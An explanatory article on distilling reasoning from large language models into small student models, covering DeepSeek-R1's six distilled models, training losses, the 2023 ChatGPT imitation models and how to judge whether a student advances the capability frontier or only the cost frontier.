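# Distilling reasoning into small AI models, and whether it advances the capability frontier

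## Distillation, the capability frontier and the cost frontier

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Engineers have long used distillation to compress large neural networks. Since January 2025 they have also used it to teach smaller models to work through hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, an ability that had seemed limited to the largest models.

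The case that drew most attention came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Alongside its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it released six student models as open-weight models, so anyone can download their trained parameters. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this model scored 28.9% on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of May 2024. A model that fits on a laptop had overtaken one of the best-known commercial models on this test. This could mean that AI had become able to do something no earlier model could, or that an existing ability had become much cheaper.

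### How a reasoning model comes about

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. More parameters let a model hold more knowledge and skill, but they also make each token more expensive to generate.

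Pre-training sets a model's parameters by training it to predict the next token across a large body of text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pre-train DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it built R1 from. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is more training of the same kind on a far smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the response the developer wants.

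A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. R1's traces run to thousands of tokens and include checks, revisions and restarts. On one set of contest problems, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average, about a tenth as many as R1. A majority vote over 64 GPT-4o answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, so sampling more short answers does not substitute for longer traces.

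Long traces of this kind came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times without being shown a worked solution, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to its base model, with sixteen attempts per question, and the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Distillation step by step

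Distillation is a second way to give a model the same skill, by copying it from a model that already has it. DeepSeek's method for training its student models is typical and simple.

The developer first collects prompts, preferably ones with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek used mostly mathematics and programming problems, with some science and logic. The teacher then answers each prompt several times. DeepSeek's teacher for the reasoning examples was a version of R1 from partway through its training. The developer then filters the responses. DeepSeek kept only those with a correct final answer, and removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general topics. Finally, the developer trains the student on the examples with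 ordinary SFT. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student began as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. It went through the 800,000 examples two or three times and received no reinforcement learning of its own.

At an average of 5,355 tokens per example, the whole set contains only about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.03% of the number used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3-Base.

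Filtering probably matters more than it seems to. A student trained on all of its teacher's output also learns the mistakes, but this one was trained only on the teacher's successful attempts, so in principle it could become more accurate than the teacher is on average.

### What the student tries to match

Training reduces a number called the loss, and distillation has three main choices of loss. Let c be the context, meaning the prompt plus every token so far. T(a | c) is the teacher's probability that the next token is a, and S(a | c) is the student's.

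The oldest choice makes the student match all of the teacher's probabilities at once:

soft-target loss = − Σₐ T(a | c) · log S(a | c)

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the method for classifiers, where a runs over classes instead of tokens. They reasoned that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers carry information. A network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and that ratio reflects what the network has learned about which things resemble each other. Because such small probabilities have little influence on training, they divided the network's raw scores z by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities, exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ). A high τ flattens the resulting distribution.

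"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports that on a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. In a further experiment, the smaller network was trained this way on images that included no 3s, and after a single bias term was corrected, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

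The second loss uses only what the teacher wrote. If y is the teacher's actual next token, then

text loss = − log S(y | c)

This is the normal SFT loss, which DeepSeek used. It gives the student less information per token than the soft-target loss, but the two are equal on average. Suppose the next token in a trace can be "so", "but" or "wait", and the teacher gives these probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The soft-target loss is 0.89 (with natural logarithms). The text loss is 0.69 if the teacher writes "so", 1.20 if it writes "but" and 1.61 if it writes "wait". The average of these, weighted by how often the teacher would write each, is also 0.89. The teacher's text is therefore a noisy sample of the same signal, as *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical essay from the American AI company Thinking Machines, also points out. With enough unfiltered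 text, the text loss pushes the student toward the same result as the soft-target loss.

In both cases the student trains on text it did not write. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including mistakes the teacher might never have made. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace this concern to older work on imitation learning, where in the worst case the effect of small errors grows with the square of the length of the task. DeepSeek's mathematical examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, which is long enough for errors to build up, but the success of its students suggests that the worst case is not the usual one.

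On-policy distillation deals with the problem by having the student write its own attempts while the teacher scores every token of them. The default loss, as *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states it, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, added up over the positions in the student's own text:

reverse KL = Σₐ S(a | c) · log [ S(a | c) / T(a | c) ]

Thinking Machines estimate this from just the token y that the student wrote, as log S(y | c) − log T(y | c). In the example above, a student that writes "wait" gets a penalty of log(0.2/0.1), about 0.69, because it gives the word twice the probability that the teacher does. A student that writes "so" gets a credit of 0.34. RLVR, by contrast, scores each attempt only as a whole, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong.

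Minimising the soft-target loss amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, and reverse KL swaps T and S. The direction hardly matters if the student can match the teacher exactly, but small students usually cannot. Song and Zheng illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a teacher's distribution with two humps. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve over both humps, which puts a good deal of probability between them, where the teacher puts little. Minimising reverse KL fits the curve to one hump and leaves out the other. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that moving towards reverse KL made a student's outputs less varied, and that the best choice depended on the task. Their basic on-policy loss uses forward KL, so the choice of divergence is separate from the choice of whether the teacher or the student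 writes the training text.

On-policy distillation with sampled tokens also rarely reinforces useful steps to which the student gives almost no probability, because the teacher can only score what the student writes. This is one reason Thinking Machines starts with SFT on a teacher's text, which can introduce tokens the student would not have produced, and then switches to on-policy training.

The three losses also differ in what they require from the teacher. Matching soft targets requires the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and teacher and student normally have to use the same vocabulary. On-policy distillation with reverse KL requires at least the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote. Training on text requires only the teacher's text, which is often all that a company selling access to a model returns, so *SODA* (2026) describes the standard on-policy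 methods as inapplicable to such a teacher.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers ways round this, in which the student still writes its own attempts but gets feedback based only on the teacher's text. Song and Zheng describe two such methods. Another model can learn to tell the student's responses from the teacher's, or the student's responses can be graded against a list of criteria drawn from comparing the two. Both methods grade whole responses, so they lose the token-by-token signal. DeepSeek's students needed neither method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that they learned from generated text by plain fine-tuning, while many frontier developers now use on-policy distillation to merge several specialist models into one.

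### Two frontiers

Whether the 1.5-billion-parameter student advanced AI depends on which frontier one has in mind. The capability frontier at date t is the best score that any existing model reaches, whatever it costs:

F(t) = the maximum of score(m), over all models m that exist at date t

The cost frontier is a curve. For every score s it gives the lowest cost at which some existing model reaches that score:

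C(s, t) = the minimum of cost(m), over all models m that exist at date t and have score(m) ≥ s

An invented example with three models shows how the two can come apart.

| Model | Released | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a general-purpose model | January | 50% | 10 cents |
| B, a reasoning model | March | 80% | 100 cents |
| C, a student of B | April | 70% | 5 cents |

In January, the capability frontier is 50%, so no model can score 70% at any price. In March, B raises the frontier to 80% and makes scores between 50% and 80% available for the first time, at 100 cents. C then cuts the price of a 70% score from 100 cents to 5, and the price of a 50% score from 10 cents to 5. The capability frontier stays at 80% because B is still the best model, and an 80% score still costs 100 cents.

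C scores twenty points higher than A and costs half as much. A headline that compared only those two would be accurate, but it would make C look like a breakthrough. If C had scored 82%, it would have moved both frontiers.

The DeepSeek case follows the same pattern. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the smallest student as achieving "superior performance compared to the best closed-source models", but that holds only if the comparison excludes reasoning models. On the same contest, the AIME, the student scored 28.9%, far below R1 itself at 79.8% and OpenAI's o1, which had already reached 79.2%. The student therefore advanced the cost frontier on the AIME but not the capability frontier. Hinton and colleagues' digit recogniser did the same, making 74 errors to its teacher's 67 with a smaller network.

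"Cost" can mean several things, and the answer may depend on which is meant. It can be the price of running a model on a question, which depends on the length of the trace as well as the number of parameters, or the computation used in training. For training, the research group Epoch AI uses the compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One of its examples is DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which DistilBERT required. A related term, catch-up progress, is the fall over time in the cost of reaching a level that some model has already reached, so by definition it concerns only the cost frontier.

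The two frontiers influence each other. A cheaper model lets researchers run more experiments and make more attempts at each problem, and some of that work may later lead to new capabilities. But showing that it has done so requires evidence beyond the lower cost.

### One attempt or many

A score also depends on how many tries a model gets. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is, and if p is the chance of success on one attempt at a given question, then

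pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions. DeepSeek-R1's pass@1 on the AIME is 79.8% and its pass@64 is 90.0%.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) points out that average pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. On a test of two questions, a model that solves each one 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. A model that solves the first question 90% of the time and never solves the second has a pass@1 of 45% but a pass@64 of only 50%. The second model is far more useful to someone who needs a correct answer on the first try, but it cannot solve one of the questions at all. Training that only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes raises pass@1 without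 changing pass@k for large k, while training that enables it to solve new problems raises both.

It is hard to establish from samples that a model never answers a question correctly. Kim and colleagues draw 256 responses to each question, and if none is correct, they can say with 95% confidence only that p, the chance of a correct response, is below about 1.2%. They call pass@k a measure of "capability", but it describes one model's range of answers, while the capability frontier compares all models at a given date.

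### The tests

Four benchmarks carry most of the evidence on small reasoning models.

The AIME, or American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 30 questions a year across two papers, and each answer is a whole number that a program can check. Each question is worth more than three percentage points, so a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is better. The student's 28.9% means it got fewer than nine questions right on average, and GPT-4o's 9.3% means fewer than three. MATH is a larger collection of competition problems at five difficulty levels, and developers usually report results on a 500-problem selection called MATH-500. GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each has four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming-contest problems labeled by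 date, so testers can use only recent ones.

The dates matter because test questions leak into training data. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions or answers, but acknowledged that this filter does not catch paraphrases.

As of late 2026, none of these tests marks the capability frontier anymore. Thinking Machines cite an 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from a later version of R1, that scores 86% on the 2024 AIME, higher than the original R1 did. An AIME score from January 2025 is still useful for showing how a model compared with others at the time.

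### Four questions for any distilled model

1. Did the student pass its teacher, and did it pass the best model of its own date? Only the latter moves the capability frontier. A student can beat a weak teacher, or a famous model from the year before, and leave that frontier where it was.

2. On how wide a range of tasks did it do so? DeepSeek's smallest student led GPT-4o on the AIME and MATH-500 but trailed it on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. A small model may win by spending what capacity it has on one kind of problem.

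3. What did it cost, with and without the teacher's share? Thinking Machines estimate that on-policy distillation reached a given AIME score for a ninth of the compute of fine-tuning on more teacher text, if that text already exists. If somebody has to pay the teacher to write it, the saving grows to about thirtyfold. The training run is the same in both estimates, and only the bookkeeping differs.

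4. Could anyone have trained it without the teacher? If reinforcement learning alone would have brought the small model to the same level, the teacher saved money. If not, a stronger model had to exist first. The question is harder to settle than it looks, because a model can have teachers that nobody chose. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have picked up some of their knowledge that way.

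## The ChatGPT imitation models of 2023

In the spring of 2023, several university groups deliberately trained models on answers from OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek may later have done by accident with its base model. ChatGPT was a few months old, and outsiders could use it but not see its parameters. In February, Meta had released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers only. The parameters leaked within about a week, so anyone with a few graphics processors could use LLaMA as a capable student and OpenAI's models as the teacher.

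### Three cheap chatbots

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) came first, on 13 March. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of ChatGPT's generation, had produced from 175 human-written instructions and answers. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

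A team from several universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. The training data came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, so the team did not have to query ChatGPT itself. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations cost around $300 and produced a model with more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

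GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote the 80 test questions and judged the answers behind that 90%. It marked each answer out of ten, and Vicuna's marks added up to 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code. The marking was also generous. LLaMA with no fine-tuning, which often fails to follow instructions, got 513 of a possible 800 marks in its own match against Vicuna. Vicuna could therefore get 92% of ChatGPT's total and still be much less capable.

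Berkeley researchers released Koala on 3 April. They also built on LLaMA and used freely available data, some of it generated by OpenAI's models. The *Koala* model card makes users subject to OpenAI's terms of use.

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, argued in an internal memo that companies retraining giant models from scratch would be too slow to keep up, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. He wrote that a fine-tuning run cost about $100 and took less than a day, and that the many people working from the same LLaMA models could build on each other's improvements. Sernau published the memo within Google in early April, according to Fortune (2023). *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (SemiAnalysis, 2023) made the full text public in May, with a note that SemiAnalysis disagreed.

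Much of this depends on the free models already being about as good as ChatGPT. Sernau thought the best of them were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He called Vicuna's evaluation "suspect" but gave weight to Koala's, in which human users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Even if he was right, the capability frontier had not moved, because GPT-4 was already well ahead of ChatGPT. A free model as good as ChatGPT would have advanced only the cost frontier.

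### The False Promise experiments

The best-known rebuttal was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023). Seven of its eight authors had built Koala. The paper calls the method "imitation", meaning distillation from a teacher whose parameters, probabilities and training data are all hidden. The students were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The main training set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT answers from a research collection and from public chat servers. The researchers varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

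In the first evaluation, about 70 crowd workers compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. They judged about 70% of the best student's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The evaluation excluded programming prompts because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers.

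The students were then tested on three benchmarks with known answers: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects; Natural Questions, which asks for short facts found in Wikipedia; and HumanEval, in which a program checks whether the model's code works. On all three, the students did no better than the untuned base models, and sometimes worse. More imitation data did not help. The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) added school mathematics problems and found the same pattern.

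Imitation worked better when it was limited to one task. ChatGPT wrote about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs similar to ten taken from the Natural Questions validation set. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter student's test score from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. The conference version repeats the experiment with summaries. The student trained on ChatGPT's summaries of web posts, then summarized news articles and was scored on word overlap with reference summaries.

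| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions (%) | News summaries (overlap score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | for that task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | for that task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | n/a | 31 | 39.9 |

It's unclear what the student learned from 6,000 trivia questions, which can't have contained many of the test's answers. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly, so some of the gain may come from learning to reply in two or three words. Conversations teach a model to reply in paragraphs, which could explain part of the drop after broad training. The paper also suggests that the conversational style may conflict with the tests. If reply style did affect the scores, the drop from 20% to 15% and the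 rise to 27% both overstate how much the student's knowledge changed.

The results on summaries also complicate the paper's claim, because broad data helped there, and at 7 billion parameters it helped almost as much as targeted data. The conference abstract is milder than the original one and says imitation can still be useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

### Style without accuracy

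The students' imitation of ChatGPT's style may explain why the crowd workers saw near-parity where the tests found none. Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the students copied that style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the student with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for untuned LLaMA to 98% for that student, the same as for ChatGPT.

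In one example from the paper, the models were asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are reinforcement learning algorithms. REINFORCE adjusts a model using the rewards it receives, which vary a lot between attempts. Actor-critic methods add a second component, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes the adjustments steadier. ChatGPT's answer is mostly right. The student's answer has the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but it includes the false claim that REINFORCE, which has no critic, uses "a separate critic for each action". The paper marks the whole answer as inaccurate, though a reader who didn't know the subject would have little reason to prefer ChatGPT's.

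### The base model as the limit

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. They reason that a model gets most of its knowledge and skill from pre-training, and that a small amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already has. LLaMA-13B was pre-trained on about a trillion tokens, thousands of times more than the largest imitation set. Fine-tuning on facts the student doesn't know may do harm, because it trains the student to guess. In their experiments, scores rose with the size of the student but stayed flat as the imitation data grew, which fits this account.

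Size is a rough stand-in for quality, though, as they acknowledge, and their smallest student was also from an older model family. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?* They fine-tuned two models of almost the same size, LLaMA 7B and its successor LLaMA-2 7B, on the same data. LLaMA-2 was pre-trained on twice as many tokens. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA scored 10% and LLaMA-2 scored 12% on GSM, a test of school mathematics. Afterwards they scored 25% and 37%. Pre-training had given LLaMA-2 an advantage that barely showed until fine-tuning, much as the base-model argument would predict.

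Wang and colleagues disputed that imitation passes on only style. Fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT conversations raised its GSM score from 14.5% to 27.0% and its MMLU score from 42.3% to 49.3%, but lowered its score on a multilingual test from 43.2 to 30.5. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's data instead lowered the GSM score to 9.5%, so different sets of imitation data can have very different effects. The two groups used different versions of the ShareGPT data and different prompts, and neither paper establishes why only one of them saw gains in mathematics.

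Among single datasets, human-written step-by-step explanations raised GSM scores the most. They averaged only 53 tokens each but brought LLaMA-13B to 40.0%, well above the ShareGPT result. They barely improved its appeal as a chatbot, however. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to text-davinci-003's 6% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the ShareGPT model.

### From finished answers to reasoning traces

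Orca, another student from 2023, combined the two ideas by training on explanations from a stronger teacher, GPT-4. *TraceForge* (2026) places Orca in the same line of work as DeepSeek-R1, whose students learned from full reasoning traces and, unlike the 2023 students, made large gains on mathematics.

Several things had changed at once since *The False Promise*, so those gains don't by themselves refute it. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) helps to separate the effects of these changes. Li, Cao and colleagues, two of whom had advised on Vicuna, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, on 17,000 of R1's traces, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

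The base model was far stronger than LLaMA-13B. Before training on any traces, it solved 84.8% of the competition problems in MATH-500, while LLaMA-13B had solved 14.5% of a school-level test. A jump on the AIME from that starting point would be expected if fine-tuning brings out existing ability, as *The False Promise* suggests. Li and colleagues also got similar results when they updated fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, a method that earlier work had found poorly suited to adding knowledge.

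The form of the data also mattered. In a controlled experiment, Li and colleagues trained the same model on 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and then on altered copies. They averaged the scores on four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Full traces with correct answers | 66.3 |
| Full traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
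| Traces without words such as "wait" | 63.0 |
| Traces with all steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Finished solutions only | 49.5 |

Two of the four tests are short, so differences of two or three points mean little. The result in the last row is much clearer. Those examples contained a correct solution with a step-by-step explanation, but not the exploration that led to it, and training on them made the model worse. The missing dead ends and checking seem to be much of what the student needs to see.

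The number of tokens probably matters less. DeepSeek's students trained on about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times the largest set in *The False Promise*. But if the 17,000 traces were about as long as DeepSeek's examples, they totaled roughly 90 million tokens, which is within the range *The False Promise* tested.

Checkable tasks changed how student models are evaluated more than how they are taught. Developers of reasoning students usually discard traces with wrong answers, yet in this experiment a student trained only on such traces lost about three points. Checkable tasks do prevent the mistake the crowd workers made in 2023 of rewarding a confident tone, because a program compares only the final number.

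### What held up

Raters' preferences are still a poor measure of a model's ability. Wang and colleagues found that, among their 13-billion-parameter models, how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in those answers. Their human raters mostly agreed with the benchmarks, but they were researchers and students with at least a bachelor's degree, not crowd workers.

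Gains are also still largest on tasks similar to the training data. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's six student models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The students scored 12.5 points higher on syllogisms but only 2.3 points higher on everyday judgments about cause and effect, where there was far more room to improve. Stored facts, the main weakness in 2023, remain hard to pass on to a small model.

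The criticism that students only imitate style has returned, now applied to reasoning traces. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small students that repeat themselves and keep second-guessing until they fail to give any answer. Li and colleagues deliberately produced similar behavior by deleting two thirds of the steps from each trace. Their student wrote nine times as much as the original model and used words such as "wait" 45 times as often, but its scores did not improve.

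Such words are not a bad sign in themselves. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled student with a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The student performs better, and its answers frequently include "wait" and "maybe", which the other model almost never uses. These words often mark a real change of direction in a reasoning trace, and a student that copies the change along with the word has learned something useful.

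Hu and colleagues make the most detailed case that students copy only the surface. R1 writes longer traces on the problems that take people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64 between trace length and human response time. The correlation is 0.34 for the distilled students, lower than the 0.53 for the instruction-tuned models. Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation overwrote a sense of difficulty that the students once had. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because at least one student, DeepSeek's smallest, started from a plain base model rather than the instruction-tuned version they tested. The students seem to be worse than their teacher at judging how much work a problem needs. But they averaged 90.0% across the tasks, against 85.7% for the instruction-tuned models, whereas the broad imitators in *The False Promise* sounded like their teacher but answered no more questions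 correctly than before.

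## DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models

The students that Hu and colleagues tested were a by-product of DeepSeek's main project, the teacher model R1. Most of the students' training data came from one stage of R1's training.

### How DeepSeek trained the teacher

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, the model that RLVR alone took from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and sixteen attempts at each. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping its reasoning and its answer in separate, labeled parts. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

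Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the sixteen rewards) / (standard deviation of the sixteen rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the sixteen attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

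During training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in R1-Zero's traces. The model also mixed English with Chinese, and its traces were hard to read, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and built R1 in four stages. The scores come from *DeepSeek-R1*, which calls the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Training stage | AIME 2024 (%) |
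|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand rewritten R1-Zero traces | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | RLVR | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | SFT of the base model on 800,000 examples | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests | 79.8 |

Human annotators and a language model rewrote the traces for Dev1 in a conversational first-person style. DeepSeek cautions that R1's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects this kind of engineering and doesn't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

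Dev2, a partly trained version of R1, generated the students' reasoning examples, so strictly speaking Dev2, not the finished R1, was their teacher. DeepSeek trained Dev3 on the same 800,000 examples, starting from the full-size base model, so Dev3 is in effect a seventh student. It scored four points higher than Dev2 on AIME, which fits the idea that a student trained on filtered traces can outperform its teacher, although that gap is little more than one question.

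### The examples and the students

Mathematics and programming account for three quarters of the 800,000 examples and, because their traces are the longest, about 92% of the tokens. Science has only 10,124 examples and about 1% of the tokens. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, compared answers with a reference answer when a simple rule could not check them. All the mathematics questions came from competitions held before 2023, so the set excludes the 2024 AIME. The general examples are much shorter, and simple greetings have no reasoning trace.

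DeepSeek chose six existing models as students. Four come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, two of them specialised in mathematics (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two of them general base models (14 and 32 billion). The other two are Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Meta had already trained the 70B model to follow instructions. Because the students differ in more than size, comparing their scores doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of size.

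Each student made two or three passes through the examples in batches of 64, which is roughly 25,000 to 38,000 updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, started at 0.0001 for the smallest student and 0.00002 for the largest, and fell to a tenth of that by the end. Examples could be up to 32,768 tokens long. DeepSeek describes the training as plain SFT on text, whereas Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as distillation with access to the teacher's probabilities.

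DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of the distilled models' training to show what distillation could do alone. It thought adding reinforcement learning "could substantially boost model performance", and other groups soon tried this.

### An uneven set of scores

The table gives single-attempt scores from *DeepSeek-R1*. Codeforces is a programming-contest website that rates competitors on a scale like chess's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's general-purpose model from October 2024, and o1-mini was a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI.

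| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
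| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter student beats GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics but trails it by 16 points on GPQA Diamond, where the student scores not far above chance. In programming, its Codeforces rating is higher than GPT-4o's, but it solves only about half as many LiveCodeBench problems.

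The 7-billion-parameter student beats GPT-4o on every benchmark except GPQA Diamond, where it trails by less than a point, and the 14-billion-parameter student beats it on all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to beat on GPQA Diamond's science questions, where only the 70-billion-parameter student outscores it, by 0.2 points. On the AIME, a math exam, even the smallest student outscores Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

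This pattern probably has several causes. The training data contains very little science. The two smallest Qwen students started from models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. GPQA Diamond also depends more on knowledge, which small models have less room to store. The scores of the two largest students fit this last explanation, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama student does slightly worse than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on the AIME but three points better on GPQA Diamond.

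Epoch AI interpreted the scores as compute-efficiency gains and found the same imbalance. The distilled models needed several orders of magnitude less pre-training compute to reach a given score on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI says a gap this large is a reason to distrust estimates based on a single benchmark.

GPT-4o is also a weak baseline on the AIME. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested the two smallest Qwen students and the models they started from under one standard procedure. The smallest student's starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 11.3% on the 2024 AIME, so it was already about level with GPT-4o's 9.3% before distillation.

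Distillation then raised that score to 28.7% and the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 20.7% to 52.3%. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions of the two models scored 12.0% and 15.7%. The starting scores are less certain than the final ones, because a base model's results depend heavily on how testers prompt it. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports 1.9% for the same 7-billion-parameter model before distillation and 46.5% after.

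### Retests and newer exams

Other groups have largely reproduced DeepSeek's AIME scores. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, ran the four distilled Qwen models 64 times on each question and got 31.2%, 54.4%, 69.2% and 71.8%, from smallest to largest. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) retested the smallest and largest of the four and came within three points of the published figures.

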